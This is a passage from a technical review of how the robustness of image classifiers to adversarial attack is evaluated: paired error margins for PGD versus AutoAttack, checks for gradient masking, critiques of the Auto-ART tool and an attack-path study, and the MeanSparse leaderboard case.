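In Case 1, PGD breaks nearly every image that the suite breaks, plus some that the suite misses. In Case 2, each attack misses many images that the other breaks. The combined accuracy is half the accuracy measured under either attack alone, and a third attack might well lower it further.

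Separate error bars hide this. Each score has a 95% margin of about three points in both cases. For the difference between the scores, the useful counts are the images that only one attack broke. If PGD alone broke b images and the suite alone broke c, out of n, then

standard error of the difference = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The difference is 7 points in both cases, with a margin of error of 1.7 points in Case 1 and 4.2 in Case 2. Treating the scores as if they came from separate sets of images would give a margin of 4.3 points in both cases.

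Pairing the results by image matters even more when the gap is small. Scores of 46.5% and 48% have widely overlapping error bars. But if PGD alone broke 16 images and the suite alone broke one, the difference is unlikely to be chance, because two equally strong attacks would split 17 disagreements that unevenly only about three times in 10,000.

These margins matter for predicting the result on new images. For the original thousand images, the 75 adversarial examples in Case 1 are enough to prove that 48% is too high, if they are valid. To check this, the evaluator should reload the saved images, measure the largest pixel change, and classify them again with the complete model. This would catch an error like the one in the multi-round attack on Ensemble everything everywhere.

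The next thing to check is whether the suite's 48% is a share of all 1,000 images or only of the 850 that the model initially labels correctly. If it is a share of the 850, it means 408 images, or 40.8% of the full thousand, and the gap disappears. The set-up differences to check after that are the weights, the image scaling, the units of ε, whether the attacks use logits or probabilities, whether the model is in evaluation mode, and whether all four attacks finished.

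If the gap remains, the evaluator should run both attacks again with new random starts. Rerunning only the suite on the 75 images it failed to break would be unfair, because new starts will break some of them by luck, and PGD might also break some of the five it missed. The evaluator can then change one setting at a time on the disputed images. If APGD breaks most of them once it uses PGD's loss, the suite's losses were unsuitable. If it needs only more restarts, the suite had too little computation. If only PGD with a very large step works, gradient masking is more likely, although APGD's momentum or step-size schedule could also be responsible.

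The evaluator can check for masking by moving each image a short distance along the signed gradient and comparing the actual change in loss with the change the gradient predicts. A large mismatch over one or two pixel levels suggests that the loss surface is too rough for gradients to guide an attack. A longer gradient-free attack should then cover all 405 images that survived both attacks, not just the disputed ones. If it broke 60 of them, the combined accuracy would fall to 34.5%, and the gradient attacks would clearly be missing adversarial examples. If it broke none, masking would be less likely but still possible, especially on a randomised model.

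### Auto-ART and the study of attack paths

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) presents an open-source tool that tries to screen for masking before a long attack. This is a sensible aim, but the evidence for the tool's masking detector is weak. The tool's main signal has the same name as the convergence measure from the study of TRADES, the first-order stationarity condition, but it leaves out how far the attack has moved and is only the average length of the gradient. The tool flags a model when this average exceeds 0.1, so a network whose gradients have vanished would score zero and pass.

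Talluri tested the tool on ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench. It flagged the two least robust models, which had robust accuracies of 60.27% and 43.21%. Masking makes accuracy under attack look too high, so low accuracy is not a sign of it. Across all ten models, the average gradient grows almost steadily as robust accuracy falls, so the average gradient seems to be a rough measure of robustness.

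The claimed 92% success rate comes from 12 unnamed configurations with known masking, and Talluri chose the threshold to reach that rate on the same 12. The paper doesn't report a false alarm rate. It also defines the 92% inconsistently, in one place as the share of flagged configurations that really mask their gradients and in another as the share of masking configurations that the tool detects.

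The tool also computes a quick index of how well the network's features separate the classes. Talluri reports a rank correlation of 0.82 between this index and AutoAttack across the ten models, where 1 means the same order, but the published table gives 0.87. None of the ten is a known case of masking, so the agreement doesn't show that the index can recognise an inflated score. Talluri also claims a 30-fold saving in time, but the paper's runtimes for the largest model, 14.9 seconds for screening and 5,420 for AutoAttack, imply a factor of about 364. The model that Talluri calls "Pang2022", with a score of 71.07%, matches a RobustBench entry from a 2023 conference paper. Until someone tests the tool on named masked models and sound ones, its verdict shouldn't replace any step of an evaluation.

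*Geometry Is Not Robustness* examines whether the path of a PGD attack reveals how robust a model is. It compares three small networks that recognise clothing, one trained without adversarial training and two adversarially trained at budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. The study concludes that average loss curves are a poor guide to robustness, because the two adversarially trained models had similar curves but robust accuracies of 8.35% and 68.24%. However, the curves come from attacks with a budget of 0.1 and the accuracies from attacks with a budget of 0.2. At 0.1, their accuracies were 72.98% and 75.26%, so one would expect similar curves.

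The study's preferred measure is the number of steps each image survives. This is partly circular, since an image that survives every step is one that the attack failed to break. The result about gradient directions is more convincing. At the first step, the average similarity between successive gradients was 0.76 on one model and 0.20 on the other, even though their robust accuracies at that budget differed by less than three points. Steady gradients are therefore not a reliable sign of robustness, at least on these networks. The study includes no model with known gradient masking and doesn't use AutoAttack, so it can't show whether attack paths help to detect a misleading evaluation.

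### A common test or a tailored one

As the DUCAT models showed, a fixed suite gives every model the same test but can still rank them in the wrong order. MeanSparse, a method that makes a trained network's features sparser, is an example from the leaderboard itself. RobustBench gives these results for a CIFAR-100 model with and without it:

| Model | AutoAttack | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
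| Original WideResNet-70-16 | 42.67% | 42.66% |
| The same model with MeanSparse | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse appears to add 2.11 points of robust accuracy. APGD with BPDA gives the modified model a lower score, which eliminates the improvement. The leaderboard doesn't mark the AutoAttack result as potentially unreliable, so the automatic warning didn't reveal the problem. On CIFAR-10, the same kind of attack lowered a MeanSparse model's robust accuracy from 72.08% to 68.94%, which put it behind models that had scored lower under AutoAttack.

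Carlini and colleagues say that if a later attack reduces a defence's accuracy from 99% to 80%, new papers should compare their results with the 80%. However, ranking models by the lowest accuracy any attack has produced favours those that nobody has tried to break with a tailored attack, because they keep their AutoAttack scores. Croce and colleagues ask for adaptive evaluations especially where AutoAttack gives a warning, but the MeanSparse case shows that unflagged models need them too. Publishing both the AutoAttack score and the lowest known accuracy, with a description of the tailored attack, lets readers see which models were tested harder.
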